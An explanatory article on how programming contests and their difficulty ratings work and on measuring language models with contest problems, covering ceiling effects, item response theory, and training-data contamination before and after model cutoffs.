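# Competitive programming as a measure of skill: difficulty, familiarity and the automation of contest problems

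## How programming contests and their ratings work

Competitive programming is a sport in which people write short programs to solve puzzles within a time limit, and a computer marks the programs. University students have competed since 1970, and secondary-school pupils have had their own international olympiad since 1989. Much of the competition now takes place online, where thousands of people can attempt the same problems at once. Most regular contestants have a rating, a number that rises and falls with their results, like a chess rating.

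### What a contest problem is

A problem usually fits on a page. It has a brief story, an exact description of the input the program will receive and the output it must print, and an example or two. It also sets limits on the size of the input, the program's running time and its memory use. The contestant has to find the mathematical question in the story, think of a method that answers it fast enough, and write the method as code.

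Many problems are hard because of the limits on input size and running time. Suppose a shop has recorded its takings for each of n days, and the owner asks q questions of the form "how much did we take from day a to day b?". Both n and q can be as large as 200,000, and the program has two seconds. The obvious program adds up the days from a to b for every question. In the worst case that takes 200,000 × 200,000 additions, or 40 billion, and an ordinary computer can do perhaps a billion in a second, so the program is correct but too slow. A faster program first goes through the list once and records S(i), the total for the first i days. The answer to any question is then S(b) − S(a − 1), a single subtraction, and the whole job takes about 400,000 steps. A contestant who already knows this trick can type it in five minutes, but anyone else has to invent it first.

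Many problems require a less routine idea. *Competition-Level Problems are Effective LLM Evaluators* (Huang, Lin et al., 2023) reproduces a Codeforces problem framed as a story about a bored student. It asks for a square grid of plus and minus signs, 2^k rows by 2^k columns, in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. The input is the number k, at most 9, and the time limit is three seconds. Trying every grid would take too long, since there are already 2^64 of them at k = 3. But a contestant can turn a valid grid into one twice as wide by arranging four copies of it in a square and flipping every sign in one copy. Starting from a single plus sign and repeating this k times solves the problem in a couple of dozen lines of code.

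The contestant submits a program to the judge, which is software that compiles it and runs it on hidden tests, inputs that the organisers prepared and keep secret. Under the default rules that Mike Mirzayanov, the creator of Codeforces, wrote for the site, a submission passes a test if it ends normally, stays within the time and memory limits and prints the correct answer. Otherwise the contestant sees a short verdict such as "wrong answer" or "time limit exceeded". Nobody marks the style of the code or asks for a proof that the method is right. A wrong program can therefore pass if the tests are weak, which is why organisers put so much effort into them.

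### Four contests

The website Codeforces holds a round about once a week. A round typically lasts two hours and has five or more problems. Codeforces sorts contestants into divisions by rating. Division 1 is for those at 1900 and above, Division 2 for those below 2100 (the two overlap), Division 3 for those below 1600 and Division 4 for those below 1400. Stronger contestants can enter a lower division unofficially, without affecting their rating. Under the site's original default rules, contestants could consult books, their own notes and the internet during a round, but could not copy other people's code or discuss the problems.

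Speed counts in the upper two divisions. According to a scoring guide by the Codeforces user djm03178, a problem loses value every minute, and each rejected attempt deducts another 50 points. In a two-hour round, a 1000-point problem solved after 30 minutes and one rejected attempt earns 1000 − 120 − 50 = 830 points. During these rounds the judge runs only some of the tests, the "pretests", and it runs the full set afterwards. Contestants can meanwhile "hack" each other by reading a rival's program and proposing an input to break it. A successful hack earns 100 points, and a failed one loses 50. Divisions 3 and 4 rank contestants more simply, by the number of problems solved. For twelve hours after those rounds, anyone can try to break the accepted programs, and every input that succeeds is added to the tests.

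The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a yearly contest for secondary-school pupils, with at most four from each country. The IOI rules for 2026 set two contest days, each with three tasks in five hours. Each task is worth 100 points, so a perfect score is 600. Tasks are divided into subtasks, typically easier versions with smaller inputs, so a contestant who cannot find the full solution can still score points. The score for a subtask is normally the worst result on any of its tests. Contestants may submit up to 50 times per task, and their best result counts. The time limits for programs are generous, for example double what the expected solution needs. Contestants work alone in C++, without books or the internet.

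In the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), each university team of three shares one computer for five hours. There are usually ten or more problems, and the judges accept or reject each program without giving partial credit. Teams are ranked by the number of problems they solve, and ties go to the team with the lower total time. Each solved problem adds the minutes from the start of the contest to its acceptance, plus 20 minutes for every earlier rejected attempt at that problem. According to the ICPC, 60,948 students on 35,480 teams took part in the regional contests that led to the 2026 finals, which have room for teams from up to 140 universities.

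AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, invited twelve people to the algorithm final and twelve to the heuristic final of its 2026 World Tour Finals, based on their top-30 places in the previous year's contests. The algorithm final has problems of the kind described above, but much harder. The public mirror of that final, *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm(Open Contest)*, gave contestants seven hours for five problems, worth 900, 900, 1500, 2500 and 2500 points.

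The heuristic final, by contrast, has a single problem. According to *AtCoder Heuristic Contest 064 Announcement* (atcoder_official, 2026), the best possible answer is hard to find in this format, so contestants compete to produce better answers than the others. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic* lasted ten hours; the 2026 edition ran over two days with a pause in submissions overnight. The ranking during the contest is provisional. Afterwards the organisers run each contestant's last valid program on new inputs, which guards against programs that happen to suit the first set.

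### How problems are made, and what becomes public

Human setters, often current or former top-ranked contestants, write the problems. A setter thinks of the idea, writes a solution and builds the tests. Testers then try the problem to check that the statement is clear and that no slow or wrong program passes. AtCoder's announcement of the 2025 algorithm final lists maroonrk as the writer and maspy and IH19980412 among the testers. Before the ICPC finals, the judges solve every problem in at least two of three groups of programming languages. At the IOI, the leaders of the national delegations meet to choose and translate the tasks, in a session scheduled to last more than six hours in 2026. From the moment they see the tasks until the contest ends the next day, the leaders may not communicate with their contestants.

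Organisers keep the problems secret before a contest, but not after it. Codeforces then lets anyone submit solutions to the problems and read other people's programs. The IOI hands out its test cases at the analysis session after each contest day so that contestants can check their marks. AtCoder's contest pages have one tab for all submissions and another for the editorial, the official written solution that organisers publish after a contest. Participants in its heuristic contests add accounts of their own approaches there. By the day after a contest, a problem that only a handful of people knew beforehand can have a public statement, hundreds of working programs and an explanation of the idea behind them.

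### Ratings of contestants

Codeforces ratings adapt the Elo system from chess, in which the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. A gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one in favour of the higher-rated player (*Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*). Because a programming round has thousands of players, Mirzayanov (2015) generalised the formula in *Open Codeforces Rating System* to give the chance that one contestant finishes above another.

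The system uses these chances to calculate each contestant's expected place. For example, if a contestant rated 1900 competes against three others rated 1500, 1900 and 2300, the chances that each of them finishes ahead of that contestant are about 0.09, 0.5 and 0.91. These add up to 1.5, and adding one for the contestant's own position gives an expected place of 2.5. In the original version of the system, as Mirzayanov described it, a contestant who does better than expected gains rating and one who does worse loses it, with larger differences producing larger changes. Points scored in the round affect ratings only by determining the order of finish.

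*An Elo-like System for Massive Multiplayer Competitions* (2021) notes that Codeforces and its older rival Topcoder built their own rating systems without academic publication or a formal statistical justification. But when the user WasylF compared Codeforces' central formula with the actual results of rounds 200 to 350, the fit looked good, with some room for improvement.

### Ratings of problems

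Codeforces puts problems on the same scale as people. One can think of the problem as an opponent whom the contestant beats by solving it. A contestant rated r solves a problem rated d during a contest with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((d − r)/400))

When r and d are equal, p is one half, so a problem's difficulty rating is the contestant rating at which a person has an even chance of solving it in the contest. A contestant rated 200 points above the problem has about a 76% chance of solving it, and one rated 400 points above has about a 91% chance. The odds reverse for contestants rated below the problem, so one 400 points below has about a 9% chance, and one 800 points below has about a 1% chance.

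A problem's rating is the value at which the formula predicts the number of contestants who actually solved it. If 100 contestants rated 1600 and 100 rated 2000 try a problem and 59 solve it, the problem's rating is 2000, because the formula then predicts 9 solvers from the weaker group and 50 from the stronger. At a rating of 1900 it would predict 79 solvers, and at 2100 it would predict 41. A plain count of solvers would be a worse guide to difficulty. As chenmark and yj12 (2016) pointed out in *Rating the Difficulty of Codeforces Problems*, the count also depends on how recent the contest was and on the day and hour it was held.

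The real calculation is more complicated because not all contestants try every problem. In *Setting problem difficulties*, tem_shett (2020) complained that the last problem of a Division 3 round, a contest for people rated below 1600, had been rated 2600. Mirzayanov explained in April 2020 that strong contestants who entered such rounds unofficially often skipped the hard problems. The calculation counted each skipped problem as a failure, which raised the problem's rating. Excluding unofficial entrants would not have fixed this, because their results are sometimes better evidence of how hard a difficult problem is. Mirzayanov changed the formulas, recalculated the ratings for the whole archive and asked users to report any that still looked wrong.

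Users found many odd ratings, especially among the hardest problems. In one round, a problem with one solver was rated 3400 and another with two solvers was rated 3600. A third problem was rated 3700 because nobody solved it during its contest, although about 130 people solved it later. One user thought the contestants had run out of time after the six problems before it. Mirzayanov responded by limiting ratings to between 800 and 3500, saying that ratings for very easy and very hard problems are not reliable. Codeforces rounds ratings to the nearest hundred, so there are 28 levels. A rating of 3500 is best read as meaning that almost nobody solved the problem during the contest, and two problems with that rating can differ greatly in difficulty.

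Difficulty in this sense means how hard a problem is under contest conditions, when contestants have limited time, other problems to solve, and no editorial to consult. Huang and colleagues consider it a strength that the rating is based on performance during the contest, because later copying and repeated submissions cannot distort it. The formula has only two inputs, one number for the person and one for the problem, so it does not take into account whether that person has solved a similar problem before.

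### Language models and how researchers score them

A language model is a program fitted to a very large body of text, much of it from the internet, to predict how a text continues. Given a problem statement and an instruction to solve it, the model produces a program, which researchers can submit to the same judge that marks human contestants. The model's training data contains little or nothing from after a date called the training cutoff, which was September 2021 for the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that Huang and colleagues used. If a problem is older than the cutoff, its statement, editorial and accepted programs may have been in the training data, but those for a newer problem almost certainly were not.

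The usual score for a model is pass@1, the share of problems it solves with a single attempt. A model's output is partly random, so researchers often take several attempts at each problem and average the results. If the judge accepts c of n programs for a problem, that problem's pass@1 is c/n, so two accepted programs out of five give 0.4. The more general pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Researchers estimate it for each problem as 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For the same five programs, pass@5 is 1. Scores for the same model can therefore differ widely depending on how many attempts are allowed.

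## What lets a problem tell the best from the rest

A problem's discriminating power is how well its results separate contestants of different skill. A problem that everyone solves affects the ranking only through how quickly each person solved it, and one that nobody solves does not affect the ranking at all. A problem is useful for comparing two people when one is likely to solve it and the other is not, so its discriminating power depends on who is competing. The first problem of a Division 4 round can rank beginners well, but it would be useless in the AtCoder finals.

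### The curve of a problem

Psychometrics, the science of measuring abilities with tests, describes this with item response theory. The theory gives each question, or "item", a curve showing how the chance of success rises with ability. Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CurveShift*, used it to analyse the results of language models. In the version that Allan Birnbaum published in 1968, the curve has two parameters:

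P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here P is the chance that a solver of ability θ succeeds. The location b is the ability at which that chance is one half, and the slope a sets how quickly the chance rises with ability. The Codeforces formula is the same curve, with each problem's rating as b and the same a for every problem, ln(10)/400, or about 0.0058 per rating point. Georg Rasch published a model with a single shared slope in 1960.

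Real problems differ in slope, which is how sharply the chance of solving them rises with a contestant's rating. Suppose contestants rated 1900 and 2100 try a problem rated 2000. Under the Codeforces formula, their chances of solving it are 36% and 64%. If the slope were twice as steep, they would be 24% and 76%, and if it were half as steep, 43% and 57%. All three problems would have the same difficulty rating, but the steepest would be much better at showing who is stronger.

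The Codeforces user greateric proposed publishing a second number to capture this, since contestants find some problems "hit or miss". Each contestant contributes (y − 0.5)/(E − 0.5), where y is 1 for a solve and 0 for a failure, and E is the chance of success under the formula. The average is 1 if the results fit the standard curve, 0 if the problem is a coin flip for everyone, and negative if weaker contestants do better. In practice, a few contestants rated close to the problem could outweigh everyone else, because their E is nearly 0.5 and dividing by E − 0.5 produces huge numbers. Someone rated 10 points above the problem contributes about +35 or −35.

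Teams can fail to solve a problem for reasons that have little to do with its algorithm, such as not noticing it. In a comment on Mirzayanov's announcement of problem ratings, one user complained that a problem from a regional team contest was rated 2500 but deserved about 1500, and suggested that its long statement had put teams off. The same user explained that an easy problem can go unsolved for hours because weaker teams look at the scoreboard and try whatever the top teams have solved, so they never open a problem that the top teams happened to skip.

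Location and slope together determine how much one result narrows down a solver's ability. Statisticians call this quantity information. It is the square of the rate at which P changes with ability, divided by the variance of the outcome. For the two-parameter curve that rate is aP(1 − P) and the variance is P(1 − P), so

information = a²P(1 − P)

The factor P(1 − P) is largest, at 0.25, when the contestant has an even chance of solving the problem. For a problem rated 1000 points below the contestant, P is 0.997 and the factor is only 0.003, so it takes about 80 such problems to provide as much information as one at the contestant's own level. Ten problems at that level estimate the contestant's rating with a standard error of about 110 points, compared with nearly 1000 points for ten of the easier problems.

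### Where the rating scale ends

The Codeforces formula gives these chances of success for five solvers, on an ordinary Division 1 problem and on one at the top of the scale:

| Solver's rating | Problem rated 2000 | Problem rated 3500 |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 0.5 | 0.0002 |
| 3000 | 0.997 | 0.05 |
| 3800 | 0.99997 | 0.85 |
| 4500 | 0.9999994 | 0.997 |
| 5000 | 0.99999997 | 0.9998 |

A rating of 3000 is already exceptional, and the best people on Codeforces are rated about 3800. A 2000-rated problem hardly separates a person rated 3000 from one rated 3800, because the weaker would fail it about once in 317 attempts and the stronger about once in 32,000. On a 3500-rated problem, the weaker will probably fail and the stronger will probably succeed, so a handful of such problems is enough to tell them apart.

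In a contest of ten problems rated 3500, the highest problem rating, a hypothetical solver rated 4500 would get a perfect score 97% of the time, and one rated 5000 almost always would. The two would usually tie, even though they are 500 points apart, the same gap as between a solid Division 1 contestant at 2000 and a strong one at 2500. In practice the scale ends less abruptly, because some problems rated at the 3500 cap are harder than that.

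A perfect record also has no natural rating. chenmark and yj12 calculated that a problem solved by nine of ten contestants rated 2000 has a rating of 1618. If all ten solve it, no finite rating fits, so they assigned it 0 by convention. Similarly, any sufficiently high rating fits the results of a solver who passes everything.

When the problems have become too easy for the contestants, a system that ranks people against each other can still separate them, but mainly by speed. Codeforces ratings, for example, depend on the order of finish. Mirzayanov reported that before one round in 2015, the contestant tourist had a rating of 3503 and an expected place of about 1.7, while Petr, at 3029, had an expected place of about 10.7.

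### Ceiling effects and loss of slope

When strong solvers succeed on nearly every problem in a set, their scores no longer separate them, which is called a ceiling effect. The problems may still be excellent, with steep curves and sound tests, and they can still rank weaker solvers. Scores can also bunch together because weak solvers pass hard problems for reasons other than skill. This flattens the curve, and harder problems of the same kind will not help.

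An average score can hide a difference in skill. Suppose a test has 50 problems rated 2000 and 50 rated 3500. An honest solver rated 3000 should pass about 50 of the easier problems and 3 of the harder ones, 53 in all. A solver rated 2000 who gets through 40% of problems by some shortcut, such as having seen the answer, and solves the rest at the normal rate should pass about 35 of the easier problems and 20 of the harder ones, 55 in all. The much weaker solver is slightly ahead on total score. The breakdown by difficulty reveals the shortcut, because this solver's success rate falls only from 70% on the easier problems to 40% on the harder ones, while the honest solver's falls from nearly 100% to 5%.

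One can distinguish a ceiling effect from a loss of slope by estimating each solver's ability from the other problems and plotting success on a given hard problem against that ability. Under a ceiling effect, the weakest solvers fail, the chance of success rises steeply with ability, and the strongest solvers all succeed. Adding harder problems separates the strongest solvers again. With a loss of slope, even the weakest solvers have a chance of success well above zero, and that chance rises only slowly with ability. Stronger hidden tests, or new problems for which the shortcut does not work, then lower some solvers' scores much more than others'.

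Weak tests often make a problem worse at telling the best competitors from the rest. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AetherCode*, measured how well tests separate right programs from wrong ones, using more than 30,000 human submissions to olympiad and university contest problems. Tests from their automatic generator rejected 89.9% of the wrong programs, so about one in ten would have counted as a solution. They then recruited 67 experienced competitors to write inputs that made the remaining wrong programs fail, until the tests rejected every wrong program in the collection and accepted every right one. The experts wrote these tests specifically to catch those programs, so the tests could still accept a new program with a different mistake.

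Problems can also stop separating stronger solvers from weaker ones when scores get close to the maximum. HumanEval and MBPP are two older sets of short Python exercises. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), frontier models scored 95% or more on both by August 2026, and most remaining errors came from faults in the data. A model that gains another point on such a set may only have matched a mistaken test.

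### Harder problem sets

Researchers responded to rising scores by collecting harder problems. Wang and colleagues observed that the best models had passed 90% on HumanEval and MBPP and 80% on LiveCodeBench, a collection of dated contest problems. They also thought Codeforces rounds were too narrow a source, because a contest of two or three hours leaves little time for problems that need a long program. Their benchmark, AetherCode, therefore has 456 problems from olympiads and university contests held between January 2024 and May 2025. Experts divided them into easy, medium and hard, with an "extreme" group for problems that no human contestant solved during the contest.

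In the original test, which covered models from 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini-high solved 35.5% of the problems with a single attempt, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 32.7% and OpenAI's older GPT-4o 4.4%. The breakdown by difficulty follows the theory closely. On the easy problems there was a wide gap between o4-mini-high, at 65.3%, and GPT-4o, at 11.6%. On the hard ones they scored 8.0% and 0.2%, and most of the other models scored below 5%. Problems that hard were barely useful for ranking the models of the time, but would become useful as models improved.

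ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026), published in July, gives scores for five newer models on both AetherCode and version 6 of LiveCodeBench. ByteDance staff helped create AetherCode.

| Model | LiveCodeBench v6 | AetherCode |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.7% | 57.8% |
| Seed2.0 Pro | 87.8% | 60.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.7% | 73.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.8% | 31.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.0% | 16.4% |

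The first four models are within 6 points of each other on LiveCodeBench but spread over 42 points on AetherCode. The ceiling effect probably explains some of this difference, but not all of it. If all problems had equal slopes and tested the same ability, the ratio between two models' odds of success would be the same on every problem. GPT-5.2's odds are 1.3 times those of Claude Opus 4.5 on LiveCodeBench and 6.1 times on AetherCode. Averaging over problems of mixed difficulty distorts this comparison, but the jump is large enough to suggest that the sets also test somewhat different skills. One of these may be writing efficient programs. Wang and colleagues found that about half of earlier Claude models' failures were for exceeding the time limit, because the models tended to write correct but slow programs on difficult problems.

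LiveCodeBench v6 has since become less useful for comparing the best models. Its newest problems are from April 2025. By March 2026, Google's Gemma 4, an open model with 31 billion parameters, scored 80.0%, according to a table in *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026). *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) notes that the OpenAI and Anthropic model cards it cites, for GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.5 and 4.6, do not report a LiveCodeBench v6 score.

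*LiveOIBench* (Zou, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) collects 403 problems from 72 olympiad contests held between 2023 and 2025, with the organisers' own tests and the human contestants' results. Each of 34 models had eight attempts per problem, and the best one counted. In results from December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 ranked first. It solved 63.03% of the problems completely, beat 81.76% of the human contestants on average, and reached the gold-medal standard in half the contests.

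LiveOIBench scores by subtask, which distinguishes levels of skill better than counting solved problems would. A task with five subtasks works like five items of increasing difficulty, so even a failed attempt provides some information. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B completely solved 47.78% of the problems and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 44.46%. But Gemini beat 71.80% of the human contestants on average and GPT-OSS-120B only 59.90%, because the human ranking includes partial credit.

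Zou and colleagues also looked for signs of memorised solutions by measuring how predictable the text of each official solution was to GPT-OSS-120B and comparing this with the model's score on the problem. The correlation was −0.08, so the model did no better on problems whose solutions were more predictable to it. This is good evidence against word-for-word memorisation in that model, but weaker evidence against familiarity with the ideas, since a model may have learned a method from a differently worded explanation.

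At the end of 2025 the best models still trailed the top olympiad contestants. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) reports that an AI system scored 535.4 at IOI 2026, against 498.27 for the best human. Vals AI's *IOI* (2026) leaderboard covers the 18 problems of the last three olympiads. On 29 October 2026 Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra both had 100%, GPT-6.1 Sol had 96.89%, and the other 43 models ranged from 95.06% down to 2.44%. The problems still rank most models very well, but they can no longer rank the first two except by cost or speed. Gemini took about 24 minutes per problem and Astra about 32. The two may still differ considerably in skill, because a model that failed 15% of such problems would have about a 5% chance of passing all 18.

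Vals AI had adopted the IOI partly because models were reaching the ceiling on the International Mathematical Olympiad.

### What the results on single problems show

Ceiling effects can also give a false picture of where models are improving. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, has tested models on tasks sorted by how long a human expert needs. Meng and colleagues compared progress on these tasks before and after September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. On tasks of 15 to 60 minutes, the success rate rose by 6 percentage points a year before the release and by 37 points a year after it. On tasks of under a minute, the rise slowed from 10 points a year to about zero. The newer models therefore seemed to have become especially good at harder tasks.

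A steady rise in ability explains most of this pattern. Meng and colleagues fitted a Rasch model, in which each AI model has a single ability and each task a single difficulty. Assuming only that ability rose steadily, they predicted gains of 38.8 points a year on the 15-to-60-minute tasks and 2 on the shortest ones. Models were already passing nearly all the short tasks, while the medium ones were in the range of difficulty where an increase in ability raises the pass rate most. The real gain was well above the prediction only on tasks of more than four hours, where it was 21 points a year instead of 13.

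To test whether the remainder was real, Meng and colleagues used LiveCodeBench results for 66 models on 1,055 problems. The models, which include o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, passed 83% of attempts on easy problems, 45% on medium ones and 18% on hard ones, so they still had much room to improve on the hard problems. Meng and colleagues estimated each model's ability from only the easy and medium problems, then used that estimate to predict its success on the hard ones. The newer models beat the prediction by about 0.40 logits (units of the natural logarithm of the odds), which is enough to raise a success rate of 18% to about 25%.

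The estimated gain of 0.40 assumes that hard problems have the same slope as the others, meaning that they separate models just as sharply. Meng and colleagues estimate that the slope for hard problems is only 0.83 times as steep, which would make the gain 0.74. If the slope were about 22% steeper than for the rest, the gain would vanish. The researchers could not estimate the slope and the gain together, because a change in one can look like a change in the other. The result also depends heavily on OpenAI's models. Without them, the uncorrected estimate falls from 0.45 to 0.15.

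Leaked solutions would also produce unexpected success on hard problems, so Meng and colleagues repeated the analysis using only problems published after each model's release, which left about 15% of the data. The uncorrected gain rose to 0.67, so prior exposure to the problems is unlikely to explain it.

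## Difficulty and familiarity: problems from before and after a training cutoff

A problem's difficulty is relative to a group of solvers. A Codeforces rating, for example, summarises how well the contestants in one round did on a problem. Familiarity is how much of the solution an individual solver has already seen, in training or in an archive. A problem with a single difficulty rating can therefore be familiar to some contestants in the round and new to others.

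Difficulty depends partly on familiarity. The problem about the shop's takings is easy for regular contestants mainly because nearly all of them know the trick. A difficulty rating reflects what contestants know on average, but not what a particular solver has seen.

### Easy or hard, familiar or new

Huang and colleagues reproduce an easy Codeforces problem that was almost certainly familiar to GPT-4. Two players face a grid of n horizontal and m vertical sticks. Each move removes one horizontal and one vertical stick that cross at a chosen point, and a player who cannot move loses. The game therefore lasts as many moves as the smaller of n and m, and the first player wins if that number is odd. GPT-4 solved the problem, which had been public for years before the model's training cutoff in September 2021.

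Another of their examples is also easy but appeared after the cutoff, so it was new to GPT-4. Given two strings of 0s and 1s, s and t, the task is to decide whether inserting copies of t into s can make the digits of s alternate. Wherever s has two equal digits side by side, a copy of t has to go between them. That works only if t alternates and begins and ends with the other digit. A contestant can check this in a few lines of code.

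The problems of AtCoder's 2025 algorithm final were hard for everyone. They were familiar to maroonrk, who wrote them, and new to the finalists.

A solver can fail a hard problem that it may have seen before. *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* (2026) tested GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on CodeContests, a collection of problems that predate both models' training cutoffs. Both models did much worse on some kinds of problem, including hard ones that require dynamic programming (building the answer to a large problem from stored answers to smaller ones). If the solutions were in the training data, that was not enough for the models to reproduce or adapt them.

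Familiarity also comes in degrees. A solver may have seen the exact statement with a working program, the same method in a different story, or only a general technique. One can add it to the Codeforces formula as a bonus f, measured in rating points:

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((d − r − f)/400))

As before, d is the problem's rating and r is the solver's, while f varies with each pair of solver and problem. A contestant rated 1500 has about a 5% chance of solving a new problem rated 2000. If having seen a similar problem is worth 600 points to the contestant, the chance rises to 64%. Researchers cannot tell from a single result whether a solver succeeded because of a high r or a high f. They need problems of similar difficulty that differ in familiarity, and a model's training cutoff provides a rough way to find them.

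### GPT-4 before and after September 2021

Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 write programs for 4,957 Codeforces problems published between 2010 and November 2023, then submitted the programs to the site's judge. The problems were grouped into three bands of difficulty. In the main test, GPT-4 gave one answer to each problem with the randomness in its output switched off. The researchers also took five random attempts per problem to estimate pass@1, the probability that a single attempt is correct.

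| Problem ratings | Main test, up to September 2021 | Main test, later problems | pass@1, up to September 2021 | pass@1, later problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800–1100 | 81.42% | 11.73% | 78.11% | 10.54% |
| 1200–1600 | 43.72% | 0% | 42.38% | 0.61% |
| 1700–2400 | 11.41% | 0% | 9.45% | 0.18% |

The rating formula can convert the first drop into rating points. A solver who passes 81.42% of problems is about 257 points above the problems' difficulty, and one who passes 11.73% is about 351 points below it. The difference is about 600 points, roughly the gap between a beginner rated 1200 and a contestant rated 1800. This is only an illustration, because it assumes that familiarity explains the whole drop and that all the problems in the band are equally difficult.

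GPT-4's solve rate fell by 70, 44 and 11 percentage points across the three bands, from easiest to hardest, but it had less room to fall on the harder problems because GPT-4 solved fewer of them before the cutoff. The main test gives no finite rating for the two harder bands after the cutoff, because GPT-4 solved nothing there. Using pass@1 instead, the drops are equivalent to about 590, 830 and 700 rating points. The last two figures depend on a handful of accepted programs, but they provide no evidence that familiarity mattered less for hard problems.

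GPT-4's estimated rating on the older problems also depended on which ones a tester chose. If the middle of each band is taken as its difficulty, GPT-4 performed like a contestant rated about 1200 on the easiest problems, 1360 on the middle ones and 1690 on the hardest. A solver who fitted the Codeforces curve would get about the same rating from all three. GPT-4's success fell more slowly with difficulty than that curve predicts, as one would expect if it had seen many of the hard problems, although the width of the bands may explain part of the difference. Its success on old problems still fell steadily as their ratings rose, reaching zero at 2400.

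Two further results suggest that GPT-4 had relied on earlier exposure. First, additional attempts helped much more on old problems than on new ones. In the middle band, a randomly chosen attempt solved 43% of the old problems, and at least one of five attempts solved 69%. On new problems, the figures were 0% and 3%. Second, more of GPT-4's failures on new problems were wrong answers on the judge's first test, which is usually the example in the statement GPT-4 was given. These made up between 49% and 68% of its failures on problems from each year of the 2010s, and about 90% on problems from 2022 and 2023.

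Huang and colleagues also directly increased two models' familiarity with older problems. They further trained CodeLlama, from Meta, and DeepSeek-Coder, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on about 7,000 contest problems from before 2017, with roughly ten solutions each. Both models then did much better on Codeforces problems from before 2017 but did not improve on recent ones.

Familiarity can also distort comparisons between models. In the easiest band, GPT-4 solved 73% of the problems from January 2020 to September 2021, and DeepSeek-Coder solved 23%. On later problems, GPT-4 solved 11.5% and DeepSeek-Coder 12.5%. The second comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-4, because DeepSeek-Coder is newer and had probably seen some of the later problems. DeepSeek-Coder solved 33% of problems from before March 2023 and 9% of those from after it.

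### Copies on GitHub

A cutoff divides problems only into older and newer ones. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, measured exposure more finely by counting how often each problem's name or number appeared on GitHub, a website where programmers publish code. If a problem is older than the cutoff and has many mentions, it has probably appeared many times in a model's training data.

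They tested GPT-4 on 6,738 Codeforces problems from before September 2021 and 1,378 from after it. For each problem they recorded the share of test cases that GPT-4's program passed, which is more lenient than the judge's requirement that it pass them all. They then fitted a regression of the form

pass rate ~ (difficulty + GitHub presence) × after cutoff

The multiplication lets the regression estimate the effects of difficulty and GitHub presence separately for older and newer problems. It expresses each effect as an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of passing a test case change when the variable rises by one unit. A ratio of 1 means no association.

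| | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub presence (logarithm of the count) | 1.045 | 1.000 |
| Difficulty | 0.084 | 0.204 |

Before the cutoff, each additional unit of GitHub presence went with 4.5% higher odds of passing. After the cutoff there was no association.

An association between GitHub presence and GPT-4's success found only among the older problems supports contamination. Programmers might prefer to publish solutions to problems that are easy, clearly written or typical of their kind, and GPT-4 might do better on such problems without having seen them. In that case, GitHub presence should also predict success on newer problems. Those also had copies on GitHub by the time Roberts and colleagues counted them in July 2023, but the copies appeared too late to be in most of GPT-4's training data.

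The evidence is good for GPT-4 but weaker for the older GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-4's 95% confidence intervals, 1.039 to 1.051 before the cutoff and 0.986 to 1.014 after it, do not overlap, while those for GPT-3.5-Turbo do. The effect is also small, since 4.5% higher odds would raise a 50% chance to only about 51%. The small effect is consistent with the large drop that Huang and colleagues found, because the regression compares older problems with few copies to older problems with many, and GPT-4 may have seen nearly all of them at least once.

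A problem's presence on GitHub did not help GPT-4 recall the problem's title from its number, so the association does not show that GPT-4 had memorised whole pages.

Experiments that plant test questions in training data confirm that repeated copies can raise scores. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) reanalysed one such experiment, in which pairs of models were trained identically except that one model in each pair also saw general benchmark questions with their answers. In the main comparison, a single copy raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point, 16 copies by 21 points and 256 copies by 40. The experimenters controlled the exposure, so the copies must have caused the gain, although the questions were not programming problems.

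Difficulty strongly predicted failure on both sides of the cutoff. Its odds ratio was closer to 1 for problems from after the cutoff, so the test-case pass rate fell less steeply as those problems got harder. Lenient scoring may partly explain this, since a wrong program can pass some tests by luck at any difficulty.

### New dates on old problems

In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft reported that GPT-4 did well on 100 problems posted after 8 October 2022, more than a year after its training cutoff. The problems came from LeetCode, a website where people practise for programming job interviews. But in March 2023 Horace He reported an informal test, which Roberts and colleagues cite, on some of the easiest Codeforces problems. GPT-4 solved all ten of those from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones.

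One likely reason is that a problem can be older than its date on a website. LeetCode does not select problems for novelty, and some begin as interview questions that users report. These questions may have circulated for years, with solutions, before they appear on the site. Codeforces setters try harder to avoid known problems, but a newly written problem may still require a method that a solver has seen many times. Researchers try to detect this by scoring how similar problems are to earlier ones.

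LeetCode problems are also considerably easier than Codeforces problems, as Jain, Han and colleagues (2025) found when they built the LiveCodeBench collection. GPT-4's better results on new LeetCode problems could therefore reflect lower difficulty, greater familiarity or both. Comparing old and new Codeforces problems gives better evidence, because they come from the same site and have similar ratings. If a problem was published after the cutoff, its statement was probably not in the training data, but the idea behind it may have been.

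### Whether the newer problems were harder

GPT-4 might also have done worse on later problems because they were harder. Codeforces rates each problem against the contestants who tried it at the time. If contestants improved over the years, a problem rated 1000 in 2022 could be harder than one rated 1000 in 2012. A solver of fixed ability would then do worse on newer problems than on older ones with the same rating, even if it had never seen any of them.

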